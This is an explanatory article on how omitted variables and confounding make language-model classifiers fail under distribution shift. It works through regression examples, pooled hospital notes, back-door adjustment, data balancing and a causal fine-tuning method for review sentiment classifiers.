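# Omitted variables and the failure of language models under distribution shift

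## What omitted variables are and how they make a language model fail

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict which words come next. Developers also use these models to predict other things, such as whether a comment is abusive or which illness a doctor's note describes. The model bases each prediction on the text it is given, but the outcome usually depends on other factors too. An omitted variable is a factor that affects the outcome but is missing from the information the model can use. For example, the same complaint means something different coming from a customer who complains every week than from one who never has, and the text alone may not show which customer wrote it.

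Such factors mostly cause harm when a model is used on data that differ from the data its developers built it on. Statisticians treat a body of data as a sample from a distribution, which describes how often each combination of input and outcome occurs. The training and test data come from the source distribution, P, and the data people use the model on come from the target distribution, Q. Any difference between P and Q is a distribution shift. Some shifts are easy to spot because the new texts look different from the old ones, but others don't change how the texts look. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) divides shifts into parts that a model can and can't observe, and argues that the established corrections deal only with the observable part.

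### A regression with something missing

The idea of omitted variables long predates language models and comes from linear regression, which finds the straight line that best predicts an outcome y from an input x. The slope of the line is how much the prediction rises for each extra unit of x. If an analyst uses the slope to measure x's own effect on y but leaves out another factor u, the slope can be wrong. This error is called omitted variable bias. It occurs when u both affects y and is correlated with x, because part of u's effect then ends up in the slope. If either condition fails, the slope is right on average.

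Suppose that sales in an online marketplace follow y = 2x + 3u, where x is how enthusiastic a product's description sounds, u is the product's quality, and y is how well it sells, with zero as the typical value of each. Enthusiasm and quality both increase sales, and quality has the larger effect, but the data don't record it. Quality is a confounder, a variable that influences both the input and the outcome, because sellers see the product they are describing and its quality affects how enthusiastically they write.

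In the training data, sellers of better products write more enthusiastic descriptions, so quality u averages 0.5x for a description with enthusiasm x. Average sales for that description are then 2x + 3(0.5x) = 3.5x. The fitted slope is 3.5, far more than enthusiasm's own effect of 2, because it includes 1.5 from the quality that accompanies enthusiasm. The slope still gives the best straight-line prediction of sales on this marketplace when quality is unknown, and a test on new listings from the same marketplace would confirm this.

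In a second marketplace, the sellers with the worst goods write the most excited descriptions, and u averages −0.5x. Average sales are then 2x − 1.5x, so the right slope is 0.5. For a listing with x = 4, the model still predicts 14, but the true average is 2. Buyers respond to descriptions and to quality exactly as they did in the first marketplace, so the coefficients 2 and 3 are the same. Only the quality of the product that tends to come with a given description has changed. A smaller change would also cause errors. If u averages f times x, the right slope is 2 + 3f, so every drop of 0.1 in f lowers the true average at x = 4 by 1.2 while the prediction stays at 14.

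Shalizi (2024), in *The Truth about Linear Regression*, a chapter of a statistics textbook, runs a subtler version on simulated data. The outcome Y is the sum of two variables, X and Z, plus a little noise, and the regression includes only X. Shalizi then changes the correlation between X and Z from +0.1 to −0.1. The spreads of X and Z stay the same and the change is barely visible in a plot, but the fitted slope falls from 1.2 to 0.79. (Part of that drop is sampling noise, since each sample has only 100 points. The exact slopes for this set-up are 1.1 and 0.9.) A regression that includes both variables gives slopes of about 1 for each, before and after the change. Shalizi worries that unmeasured variables can shift "without your noticing anything", whereas an analyst can at least notice when the inputs shift.

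People who build predictive models have often worried little about omitted variables, with some justification. Allison (2014), in *Prediction vs. Causation in Regression Analysis*, calls omitted variable bias the most important threat to causal conclusions from non-experimental data but "much less of an issue" for prediction, where the aim is only to do as well as possible with the variables at hand. In an open econometrics text, *Internal and External Validity when the Regression is Used for Forecasting*, a regression on Californian school data predicts a district's average test score as 698.9 minus 2.28 times the number of students per teacher. It leaves out the share of pupils still learning English, learning opportunities outside school and much else. A parent choosing where to live can still use the formula to find districts that score well, but a superintendent who wants to raise scores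 can't use it to work out what smaller classes would do.

Leaving out u does no systematic harm to the parent's predictions as long as u keeps the same relation to x. If that relation changes, however, the predictions suffer. Suppose the parent moves to a state that sends extra teachers to its struggling schools. Small classes would then go with low scores, and the formula would point the parent to the wrong districts. Allison allows for something like this, adding that a correct causal model would plausibly be more stable across populations than a predictive model built from whatever was available.

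### Which part of the prediction shifts

None of this depends on straight lines. For any input x, outcome y and omitted variable u, the rules of probability give

p(y | x) = Σ_u p(y | x, u) · p(u | x)

In other words, the chance of an outcome given the input x is an average of its chances given x and each possible value of u, weighted by how common that value is among cases with input x. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Fine-Tuning under Latent Confounded Shift*, use this identity to show why classifiers fail when there is a hidden variable. The first factor, p(y | x, u), is the same in training and in use, but the second, p(u | x), changes, so p(y | x) generally changes too. On the marketplace, the first factor describes how buyers respond to copy and quality, and the second describes how good the products behind a given piece of copy tend to be.

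Training fits only the left-hand side, which combines the two factors. Yu and colleagues point out that data on x and y alone are not generally enough to work out either factor separately. A developer therefore needs further data or assumptions to keep the stable factor and replace the other.

The identity also helps make sense of the kinds of shift that researchers have named. In a covariate shift, inputs change in frequency while the outcome expected for each input stays the same. If the second marketplace had merely had more enthusiastic descriptions, with quality following enthusiasm as before, that would have been a covariate shift, and the slope of 3.5 would still have worked. In a label shift, outcomes change in frequency while the texts typical of each outcome stay the same. In a concept shift, the relation p(y | x) itself changes, as it did in the example. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy,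 Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) traces these shifts to where a hidden variable acts. If it acts only on the inputs, and the inputs drive the outcome, the result is a covariate shift. If it acts only on the outcome, and the outcome shapes the input, as an illness shapes the note about it, the result is a label shift. If it acts on both, every kind of shift can occur at once. Reddy and colleagues have the hidden variable itself become more or less common, whereas Yu and colleagues keep its frequency fixed and alter its influence on the input, but both changes alter p(u | x).

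Reddy and colleagues also give a simulated case in which pooling the training data makes things worse. Within each of several settings, y rises with x. But the hidden variable's average differs between settings, and a regression on the pooled data slopes downwards, so the model gets even the direction of the relation wrong. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox.

Whether a given change counts as a covariate shift depends on what one can measure. For someone who records product quality, the move between marketplaces *is* a covariate shift: sales average 2x + 3u in both places, and only the mix of cases differs. For a model without the quality column, the same move is a concept shift. Lin and colleagues build their analysis on this point. They assume that the expected error for a given case is stable once one conditions on the full text and on every relevant outside variable, and then ask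 what goes wrong when the model has only its own numerical summary of the text. (Their answer is a bound on the worst case, which a later section derives.)

*LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), a study of prediction from tables of data, argues that most shifts in image recognition are in the inputs, because people label the same picture the same way wherever it appears. In tables, it argues, the relation between inputs and outcome often changes too, because of missing variables and hidden confounders. Text tasks probably include both kinds. Deciding whether a sentence mentions a dog is like image recognition, while predicting from a patient's notes whether the patient will be back in hospital within a month is much more like predicting from a table with missing columns.

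Much of the research on this problem distinguishes between observing and intervening. To observe x is to find that it has some value, which arose in the usual way. To intervene, written do(x), is to set that value from outside. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* gives the example of Cheryl, who has a potassium deficiency on 20% of days. The deficiency makes her more likely to eat a banana and more likely to get a migraine, raising the chance of each from 0.1 to 0.9. On days when Cheryl happens to eat a banana, the chance of a migraine is about 0.65, since the banana is a sign of the deficiency. If someone else decides whether she eats one, the chance is 0.26 either way, because the choice carries no information about her potassium. In the identity above, an intervention replaces p(u | x) with p(u), removing the link from the hidden variable to the input. If the marketplace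 rewrote a random selection of listings to an enthusiasm of 4, their quality would still average zero and their sales would average 8, compared with 14 in the first marketplace and 2 in the second.

### Why text is observational data

The surest way to break that link is to assign x at random. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (Feder, Keith and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with an online forum whose users can show a male or a female icon. The forum's owners want to know whether the female icon reduces the number of likes a post gets. One confounder is topic, since users with the female icon may write more often about subjects that the audience likes less. Another is experience. Suppose that the male icon is the default, that only experienced users change it, and that experienced users write more popular posts. Topic then makes the female icon look harmful while experience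 makes it look helpful, and a raw comparison mixes the two effects in unknown proportions. If the forum flipped a coin to choose each post's icon, and stopped authors from changing it, neither topic nor experience could affect which icon a post had.

The people who wrote the texts in a training set chose what to write about, on which site, for whom and why, rather than being assigned these at random. Those choices tie the wording to circumstances that the text may not mention. Economists have the same problem, and *Introductory Econometrics* introduces omitted variable bias by noting that they mostly have observational data and seldom a controlled experiment. Text has more possible omitted variables, and they are less clearly defined, because almost anything about a person's situation can affect how the person writes.

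Many datasets get their outcomes from annotators, people paid to label texts, and researchers often assign the texts to them at random. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (2024) treats this as effectively a randomised experiment. A strict annotator is as likely to get one text as another, so strictness can't be correlated with wording. The same is true of every other trait of the annotator, so none of them meets the second condition for omitted variable bias. The author's traits can still be correlated with wording, however. Random assignment also doesn't help if the people whose judgement counts later are stricter as a group than the annotators were, since every prediction would then be too generous, whatever the text.

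### Two ways for a variable to be missing

Lin and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a model may lack a variable. The variable may lie outside the text, like the traits of the author or annotator, or the institution the text came from. Or it may be in the text, where a human reader could find it, but missing from the model's representation h(X), the list of numbers into which the model turns the text X.

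The second kind of loss is easy to see in simple representations. *Text and Causal Inference* (2020), a review, notes that even the simplest statistical adjustments require an analyst to first reduce the text to something smaller, such as word counts or a set of topics. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" have identical word counts, so if the outcome depends on who bit whom, no later processing of the counts can recover that information.

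The models behind today's chatbots, strictly speaking, keep all of the text in their internal states, so Lin and colleagues go too far in saying that such loss is almost inevitable whenever raw text becomes a list of numbers. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that in a standard model of this type two different prompts almost surely produce different internal states, and that ordinary training preserves this property. They also compared the states of 100,000 prompts with one another, about 5 billion comparisons in all, and found no two alike. Their algorithm then rebuilt 100 prompts of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) from the internal states of GPT-2 Small without error.

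But information can be present in a representation and still be unusable. An encrypted letter, for example, contains everything the original does but is no help to someone without the key. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines a measure of information that depends on the observer's modelling power and computing resources. By this measure, computation can create information by turning data into a form the observer can use. So for modern models, "lost in the representation" is better read as "present, but not in a form that the prediction uses". The practical problem is the same either way, but it is more likely to be fixable if the information is present.

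A larger or better-trained model can repair this second kind of omission. Lin and colleagues find some evidence of this in mathematics problems. When the logic of the problems changed, GPT-4.1, the strongest model they compared, seemed least affected by omitted variables. When only surface details changed, all the models seemed similarly affected. Lin and colleagues suggest that the remaining effect may come from factors outside the text, which a model could not correct for by reading the text better.

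A model can also infer some of what a text leaves out, because writing reflects the writer. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) estimated the ages of 300 synthetic authors using only 8,192 numbers from the internal state of a Qwen model, under 0.2% of that state. The estimates were off by 6.56 years on average, compared with 11.30 for always guessing the median age. More than half of the estimates were still off by over five years. Age may well be easier to infer from the writing of synthetic authors than from that of real ones.

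Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, asked six models to match three handwritten exam answers on happiness to a 17-year-old, a 28-year-old and a 45-year-old. The teenager had written the most formal and hedged answer. Claude Fable 5 placed it correctly in 33 of 36 trials, while DeepSeek V4 attributed it to an adult in 38 of 42. The three weakest models did no better than chance overall, though their stated confidence averaged 73% to 88%. When Lee asked for an age without listing the options, even Claude Fable 5 was right only 26% of the time. Lee picked the three texts because they run against the stereotype, so they can't show how often such mistakes happen, but they do show what the guess is based on. Formal writing usually comes from adults, and a model that infers age from formality is relying on p(u | x), the factor that shifts. A teenager writing for a teacher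 is a small distribution shift. Adding one sentence about writers adapting to their audience raised one model's accuracy by 21 points but made no detectable difference for the three weakest.

Making a model larger stops helping once the model has used all the information the text contains about the omitted variable. If a delighted customer and a sarcastic one both write "great, thanks a lot", and nothing else in the message differs, every model receives the same input for both and has to give both the same prediction. The best it can do is predict the average over the people who send that message in the source distribution. More training data from the same source only makes the estimate of that average more precise. A model trained on a hundred times as many listings from the first marketplace would estimate the slope of 3.5 very precisely, but it would still predict 14 for a listing with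 x = 4 on the second marketplace.

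## Clinical notes pooled from several hospitals

Software that finds mentions of drug abuse in doctors' notes needs many labelled examples. One hospital seldom has enough, so developers pool notes from several. The pooled data record which hospital each note came from, but the finished model receives only the text. Hospitals differ in their templates, abbreviations and phrasing, and in how often their notes mention drug abuse. A classifier can therefore infer the hospital from a note's style and base its prediction partly on that hospital's rate. In *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification*, Ding, Sheng and colleagues (2023) call this problem confounding by provenance.

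Their data come from SHAC, a collection of the social history sections of 4,405 notes. Of these, 2,528 describe chronic pain patients at the University of Washington, and 1,877 describe intensive care patients in MIMIC-III, a public research database. Drug abuse appears in 41.1% of the Washington notes and 19.8% of the MIMIC notes. Ding and colleagues think this gap mostly reflects how SHAC's creators selected the notes, since they deliberately picked many that were likely to mention risk factors. A hospital that ran the model on every incoming note would probably see a different rate.

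Deleting the hospital's name from the notes doesn't solve this. As *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* (2023) points out, a model can easily infer the site from other patterns in the data. Sites differ even in which patients get laboratory tests and what counts as a normal result.

### How a classifier borrows a hospital's rate

Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, write Y for the outcome and Z for the provenance, and split what style reveals about the outcome into two factors:

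P(Y | style) = Σ_z P(Y | Z = z) · P(Z = z | style)

A model's prediction from style alone depends on the rate of the outcome at each hospital and on how strongly the style points to each hospital. Suppose two hospitals contribute equally many notes, and 80% of the notes at hospital 1 are positive, compared with 20% at hospital 2. If a note in a certain style has a 95% chance of coming from hospital 1, the model predicts a 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 77% chance that it is positive. If the two hospitals' rates then swap, the true chance becomes 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 23%, but the model still predicts 77%.

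In the previous section's marketplace example, quality kept its effect on sales, but the descriptions that went with it changed. Here the link between style and hospital stays the same, and a hospital's rate of Y changes. Tan and colleagues call such a change in P(Y | Z) a provenance shift.

A real classifier also uses the content of the note, and strong evidence in the content can outweigh the style. Suppose a note in the site 1 style also contains a phrase that is four times as common in positive notes as in negative ones, at both hospitals. By Bayes' rule, the model's estimate rises from 77% to 93%, while the true probability after the swap is 54%. If the phrase is a hundred times as common in positive notes, the model's estimate is 99.7% and the true probability is 97%. The error from using style to infer the hospital's positive rate is therefore largest when the content gives little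 evidence about the outcome.

### Back-door adjustment

The main remedy in this line of work predates today's language models. Landeiro and Culotta first published it in 2016 and extended it in *Robust Text Classification under Confounding Shift* (2018). Their example is a classifier that predicts from tweets whether someone smokes. In its training data, 90% of the women and 50% of the men smoke, so the classifier treats words typical of women as evidence of smoking. If only 10% of the women among new users smoke, relying on those words leads to errors.

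Their method needs the confounder Z (gender, in this case) for the training data but not for new cases. It has two steps. In training, they fit a model of the outcome given both the text and Z, and count how common each value of Z is. For a new text, they compute the prediction once for every possible value of Z and average the results:

p(y | x) = Σ_z p(y | x, z) · p(z)

An ordinary classifier in effect weights the same predictions by p(z | x), the probability of each value of Z given the text. Replacing this with p(z) removes the text's clues about Z from the prediction. An intervention makes the same replacement, and Landeiro and Culotta took it from the back-door adjustment, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl devised to estimate causal effects. In the example with two hospitals, the adjusted prediction from style alone is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 50%, which is 27 points off both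 before and after the swap. The unadjusted prediction of 77% is exact before the swap but 54 points off after it.

One recorded variable can counteract thousands of words. Landeiro and Culotta use logistic regression, which gives each word a weight, and they penalise large weights during training. Once the model has a column for gender, it puts less weight on words that merely hint at gender. The researchers strengthen this effect by entering gender as 10 instead of 1, so that a small weight on that column has a large influence. In one experiment, the model predicted whether Twitter users lived in New York or Los Angeles, from data in which 90% of the New Yorkers were men. The adjustment pushed the weights of words like "makeup" and "bestie" close to zero but left most of the weight on "brooklyn" and "dodgers".

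When the link between gender and city changed a lot between training and test, the adjusted model was about 20 percentage points more accurate than plain logistic regression. When the link stayed the same, it was at most about 2 points worse than the alternatives. The method also helped, though less, with a naturally occurring shift in tweets by members of the US Congress. But adjusting for the reviewer's gender slightly worsened predictions of whether Yelp reviews were positive, apparently because the reviews contained little information about gender. Wrong entries in the gender column also reduced the benefit.

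Ding and colleagues applied the method to the SHAC notes. They trained on samples in which 50% of the Washington notes and 20% of the MIMIC notes were positive, then tested on 1,287 combinations of other rates and mixtures. They measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which scores how well a model ranks positive notes above negative ones and has a maximum of 1. As MIMIC's share of the positive notes rose, the unadjusted models got worse, and the adjusted ones ended up scoring 0.02 to 0.06 higher. When MIMIC's share fell, the unadjusted models scored 0.01 to 0.02 higher.

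That second result seems predictable, though Ding and colleagues treat it as a puzzle about when the method applies. A shift in that direction makes Washington notes even more likely to be positive relative to MIMIC notes. The hospital therefore predicts the label better than it did in training, and a model that uses the hospital benefits from the shift.

They also tried larger language models as a source of text representations. In *Enhancing Robustness of Foundation Model Representations under Provenance-related Distribution Shifts*, Ding, Sheng and colleagues (2023) compared Llama 2 with a simple record of which words each note contains. They measured robustness by how steeply performance fell as the shift grew. In one setting on SHAC, the slope was 0.013 for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 0.016 for the word record, so Llama 2 was barely more robust. Back-door adjustment reduced the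 slope for Sentence-BERT, a smaller language model, from 0.035 to 0.005 in another setting, but made relatively little difference for Llama 2.

### What a robust classifier would have to satisfy

Ideally, a note would get the same prediction whichever hospital had written it. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, turned this idea into a definition. Let X(z) be the text that would have existed if Z had been z and everything else had stayed the same. They call f counterfactually invariant when changing Z alone never changes its prediction:

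f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′

Nobody can check this directly, because no patient's visit produces two notes from two hospitals. Veitch and colleagues therefore derived a consequence that ordinary data can test. When the outcome shapes the text, as drug use shapes what a doctor writes down, a counterfactually invariant predictor must satisfy

f(X) ⊥ Z | Y

The prediction is independent of the hospital given the true outcome. Among patients who abuse drugs, the scores from the two hospitals have the same distribution, and the same holds among patients who don't.

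The condition protects against provenance shift because, if positive notes get the same spread of scores at both hospitals, and so do negative notes, the average error doesn't depend on which hospital the positive notes come from. Tan and colleagues prove that, under this condition, the expected error stays constant however P(Y | Z) changes, as long as the overall share of positives is unchanged.

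The right condition depends on whether the text causes the outcome or the outcome causes the text. Veitch and colleagues show that predictions should be independent of Z outright when the text causes the outcome, as a product review influences the votes on its helpfulness, and a hidden common cause links Z to the outcome. Requiring outright independence for the hospital notes would do harm, because a perfect classifier would label 80% of the notes at site 1 positive and 20% at site 2, so its predictions would depend on the hospital.

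Passing the test doesn't prove invariance. The condition concerns the distribution of scores, so a classifier could score individual notes differently because of their hospital and still pass if the differences cancelled out.

### Simulating shifts with DeconDTN-Toolkit

Tan and colleagues built their toolkit to measure how badly provenance shift harms a model and which methods help. The toolkit creates shifts by selecting from existing labelled texts, without altering any text or label. It expresses the link between provenance and outcome as

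log α = log [ P(Y = 1 | Z = 1) / P(Y = 1 | Z = 0) ]

with logarithms to base 10. A value of zero means that both origins have the same rate. All the training sets have log α = −0.6, a ratio of about 1 to 4. Since the experiments also keep both outcomes and both origins equally common, the two rates are 20% and 80%, as in the worked example. The test sets range from −1 to 1, and the main test of robustness, at 0.6, is the case where the rates swap.

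The toolkit supports six prediction tasks. In three of them Z is where the texts came from:

- SHAC, with the two hospitals as before.
- MIMIC-Location, where the model predicts death in hospital from notes of the first 48 hours. Z is whether the patient came through the emergency room or by another route.
- HateSpeech, which combines synthetic text with posts from a white supremacist forum.

In the other three tasks, Z is an attribute: the patient's sex in another mortality task, whether an online comment mentions Black people, and the genre of the text in a test of logical inference. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a language model from 2018, on each of the six tasks, meaning they continued its training on that task. BERT is far smaller than current models, so the exact figures may not carry over to them.

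Their main measure is worst-group accuracy, which here means accuracy at the origin where the model does worse. After the swap, ordinary training scored 0.83 on SHAC, 0.51 on HateSpeech and 0.37 on MIMIC-Location. Random guessing would score 0.5. A classifier that used only the hospital would be right 80% of the time in training and 20% after the swap. The MIMIC-Location score is closer to that 20% than to good performance, probably because early notes contain little information about who will die, whereas drug use is often recorded explicitly in social history sections.

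With ordinary training, accuracy on the original distribution was high early on, while accuracy after the swap rose slowly or even fell. Tan and colleagues also used the shifted test data to choose when to stop training. Even with this unrealistic advantage, they found no stopping point that gave a satisfactory model.

### Predicting performance after the shift

Developers would like to predict before release how a model will perform after a shift. Across five training runs that differed only in their random seeds, accuracy on the original distribution did not reliably predict accuracy after the shift, though five runs of one model are weak evidence for a general rule. The size of the shift was a much better predictor. In the three tasks based on origin, a linear fit in log α accounted for 86%, 94% and 97% of the variation in worst-group accuracy.

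The close fit follows largely from arithmetic. A model's accuracy at one hospital is the average of its accuracy on positive and on negative notes, weighted by how common each is. If a model gets 95% of a hospital's positive notes right and 50% of its negative ones, its accuracy is 86% when 80% of the notes are positive and 59% when 20% are. The simulation changes only the weights, so accuracy has to change almost linearly. The method is easy to use because a developer needs only the two accuracies for each hospital. But at real hospitals the templates and patients also change, and the simulation leaves those changes out.

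Tan and colleagues recommend running such a stress test before release, then monitoring α in the incoming data to estimate current performance. But calculating α requires knowing both the outcome and the origin of recent notes, so someone has to keep labelling a sample.

### Nineteen methods and a simple one that works

The toolkit includes nineteen training methods, and Tan and colleagues compared eighteen of them in full. Two of the methods, downsampling and upsampling, break the link between a note's hospital and its outcome in the training data. Suppose 200 notes from the worked example include 80 positive and 20 negative notes from site 1, and 20 positive and 80 negative notes from site 2. Downsampling keeps 20 notes from each of these four groups and discards the other 120. Upsampling repeats notes from the two smaller groups until each has 80. Either way, half the notes at each site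 are positive, so recognising the hospital no longer helps a model predict the outcome.

The table gives worst-group accuracy after the swap for some of the methods. The last column shows the average over the three tasks in which Z is an attribute.

| Method | SHAC | MIMIC-Location | HateSpeech | Average of these three | Average of attribute tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
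| Downsampling | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Upsampling | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| LISA | 0.87 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Deep feature reweighting | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.42 |
| Adversarial training (DANN) | 0.85 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.34 |
| Conditional adversarial training (CDANN) | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.38 |

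The best of the more elaborate methods were LISA, which blends pairs of training examples, and deep feature reweighting, which retrains only the network's last layer, using a balanced subset of the data. Both involve some balancing. The thirteen methods without balancing averaged between 0.56 and 0.59 on the first three tasks, compared with 0.57 for ordinary training.

Many of those thirteen try to make the model's internal representation uninformative about Z. DANN, for example, trains a second network to predict the provenance from the representation, and trains the main network to make those predictions fail. It aims for unconditional independence, which is the wrong condition when the outcome shapes the text. But choosing the right condition isn't enough if training fails to achieve it. CDANN comes closer to the right condition by taking the outcome into account, and it did no better.

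Tan and colleagues also measured how well each model ranks the notes, again by the area under the precision-recall curve. In the three tasks based on origin, downsampling raised the average score over all notes together from 0.69 to 0.76. When they scored each origin separately and then averaged, ordinary training got 0.74 and downsampling 0.73. Ordinary training thus ranks the notes within one hospital about as well as downsampling does, which suggests that downsampling mainly improves the comparison of notes from different hospitals. That makes sense if recognising the hospital shifts the scores of all its notes up or down together.

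Tan and colleagues left the nineteenth method, back-door adjustment, out of the main comparison because its inventors had not meant it for networks that are fine-tuned as a whole, and because it generally did worse. With default settings it scored 0.52 on SHAC, against 0.83 for ordinary training, although it did better on the mortality task with patient sex (0.39 against 0.28). They still recommend it to developers whose models prove sensitive to the shift. That advice looks doubtful for a fine-tuned network on these figures, though the earlier results support it for logistic regression.

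### When balancing fails

Balancing also has limits. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, tested it on images of handwritten digits with a band of coloured noise that was linked to the label in training. In the simplest case, balancing raised accuracy in the worst group from 0.38 to 0.84 on test images where colour and label were unrelated.

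They then added a second marker, a green cross whose position was also linked to the label, but balanced only for colour, and worst-group accuracy was 0.56. In pooled notes, the second marker might be the ward or the doctor, and balancing by hospital would not remove its link to the label. In another version, the colour depended on the label and the confounder together, and worst-group accuracy fell to zero. Something similar could happen if one hospital used a special template only for patients with a drug problem. The template would then indicate both the hospital and the outcome, and changing how many notes are kept could not separate the two.

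Balancing can also leave too little data. Landeiro and Culotta predicted whether film reviews were positive, with horror films as the confounder. There were so few horror films that a balanced subset gave results about ten points worse than the other methods. Tan and colleagues warn that the problem grows quickly when Z has many rare values, such as hundreds of uncommon illnesses.

### Purging the variable or controlling for it

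Continuous variables such as age are even harder to balance, because they first have to be divided into groups. Pfeuffer, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks*, compare two other ways of handling a known variable Z. One purges Z by making the predictions uncorrelated with it. The other adds Z to the model as a control variable, as regression analysts have long done. Their experiments use only images.

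They assume that the average outcome is a sum of a part due to the image X and a part due to Z:

E[Y | X, Z] = β₀ + f_X(X) + f_Z(Z)

A network trained on images alone learns f_X(X) + E[f_Z(Z) | X], plus the constant β₀. The term E[f_Z(Z) | X] is the omitted variable bias. It corresponds to the 1.5 that omitting quality added to the slope in the marketplace example.

Purging can go wrong in two ways. Suppose a network predicts an illness from brain scans and age is the confounder. Some of the brain changes caused by ageing may themselves raise the risk of illness, and purging age removes this useful information along with the bias. The second problem arises when developers purge the predictions after training by subtracting whatever age can explain. The network was not given the patient's age and only estimated it from the scan, so subtracting the average estimate for 50-year-olds leaves an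 error for a 50-year-old whose brain looks 60. Purging during training avoids this leftover bias but still loses the information.

Pfeuffer and colleagues instead train the network as usual, then refit its last layer with Z as an additional input, using data that wasn't used to train the earlier layers. They predict by averaging over the values of Z, which is back-door adjustment again. They avoid fitting everything at once because a flexible network can reproduce the effect of age from the scans, and the training data then doesn't determine which part of the prediction belongs to which input. The same difficulty may explain why back-door adjustment did so poorly in fine-tuned BERT, although Tan and colleagues did not test this.

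They tested the method by predicting high alcohol consumption from brain scans in the UK Biobank, a large health study. They resampled the training data so that age was linked to drinking, and tested on data without that link. They measured the chance that the model ranks a random heavy drinker above a random other person, so guessing scores 0.5. Ordinary training scored about 0.70 when age and drinking were not linked in the training data and about 0.62 when they were. Adding age as a control recovered most of the loss, while methods that removed information about age after training recovered only a small part. Deep feature reweighting, with age divided into groups, came closest to the new method.

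If the control variable Z is recorded with errors, part of the bias remains, however much data there is. The method also assumes that the effects of X and Z add up, which would be false if, say, the same phrase meant different things at different hospitals.

Balancing, back-door adjustment and control variables all require training data in which Z was recorded. Tan and colleagues state that if Z is entirely hidden and has no proxy (a measured variable that carries partial information about it), identifying a shift in P(Y | Z) is "mathematically intractable". As with any hidden variable, texts and outcomes alone aren't enough to separate the two factors behind a prediction. Their first recommendation is therefore to identify variables that could confound the outcome before collecting any data, while it is still possible to record them.

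## Review classifiers that learn the source instead of the sentiment

Often nobody has recorded where the training texts came from, which rules out balancing and back-door adjustment. For example, a company might train a sentiment classifier on a single file of Amazon and Yelp reviews. If the Amazon reviews are mostly positive, anything in a review that hints at Amazon, such as a web address, will predict a positive label. Yu and colleagues designed a training method called Causal Fine-Tuning for this situation, where there is only one training set and it doesn't include the confounder.

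The main test uses real reviews with the string "amazon.xxx" or "yelp.yyy" attached to the words "the" and "and". In the training data, each string goes with one of the two labels 90% of the time. The test sets lower this agreement in steps to 10%. If "amazon.xxx" goes with positive reviews in training, it appears mostly in negative reviews in the 10% test set.

### Why ordinary fine-tuning fails

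When both labels are equally common, a string that agrees with a label 90% of the time multiplies the odds of that label by nine. Suppose a review's wording makes it four times as likely to be negative as positive, but it also contains "amazon.xxx". In the training data, the odds that it is positive are then 9 to 4, a 69% chance. A model that has learned the training data perfectly will call such reviews positive, and it will usually be right. Once the agreement falls to 10%, the true chance is 3%, but the model still predicts 69%.

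Ordinary fine-tuning only minimises the average error on the training data. "Amazon.xxx" and "delightful" both reduce that error, and nothing in the data shows that the first is an accident of data collection and the second is an opinion. A developer also can't run the test for counterfactual invariance from the previous section, because it requires knowing each text's source.

### Causal Fine-Tuning step by step

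Yu and colleagues reason that if nobody knows how the hidden variable u will be linked to the text once the classifier is in use, the cautious choice is to predict as if the text carried no information about u. They therefore aim for p(y | do(x)), as back-door adjustment does when the variable is recorded. Since u is not recorded, their method uses the pretrained model as it was before it saw any of the labelled reviews.

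1. **Keep a frozen copy.** The developer makes two copies of BERT, fine-tunes one on the labelled reviews as usual and leaves the other unchanged. Each review then has two representations, R₀ from the frozen copy and R₁ from the tuned one.

2. **Learn what the two agree on.** A small network compresses either representation into a shorter list of numbers, C. Training pushes the C computed from R₀ and the C computed from R₁ towards each other. A network could achieve perfect agreement by giving every review the same C, so the training objective also rewards variety, measured by the entropy H:

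   L = E‖p(c | r₀) − p(c | r₁)‖² − H(p(c | r₀)) − H(p(c | r₁))

3. **Extract the features likely to shift.** BERT's first layer, the embedding layer, gives each token a list of numbers that doesn't yet depend on the surrounding words. The method cuts the review into ten stretches, averages the numbers within each stretch and then across stretches, and passes the result through another small network. The output, Φ, reflects which words and strings occur but very little about how they fit together.

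4. **Average over other reviews' features.** To classify a review, the method keeps its C but swaps in the Φ of other reviews from the same batch. It does this 20 times and averages the predictions:

   p(y | do(x)) = Σ_Φ′ p(y | Φ′, C) · p(Φ′)

In the example, suppose C reflects the wording and Φ reflects the inserted string. The prediction is 69% positive with features from an "amazon.xxx" review and 3% with features from a "yelp.yyy" review. If both strings are equally common, the average is 36%, so the classifier calls the review negative whichever string it contains.

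The published procedure departs from this formula by also shuffling Φ during training, so the classifier learns from one review's C and label together with another review's Φ. The other review's features don't help predict the label, so training does little to make the classifier use them. The shuffling may therefore work more like added noise than like the adjustment in the formula.

### What has to be true for this to work

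The derivation assumes that the text affects the label only through C. With C fixed, changing the low-level features would not change the label, although a hidden cause could still make the features and the label correlated. This assumption would fail if a word like "refund" affected the label in a way that C missed. The derivation also assumes that the hidden variables have the same distribution in use as in training, and that whatever the frozen and tuned representations share is stable.

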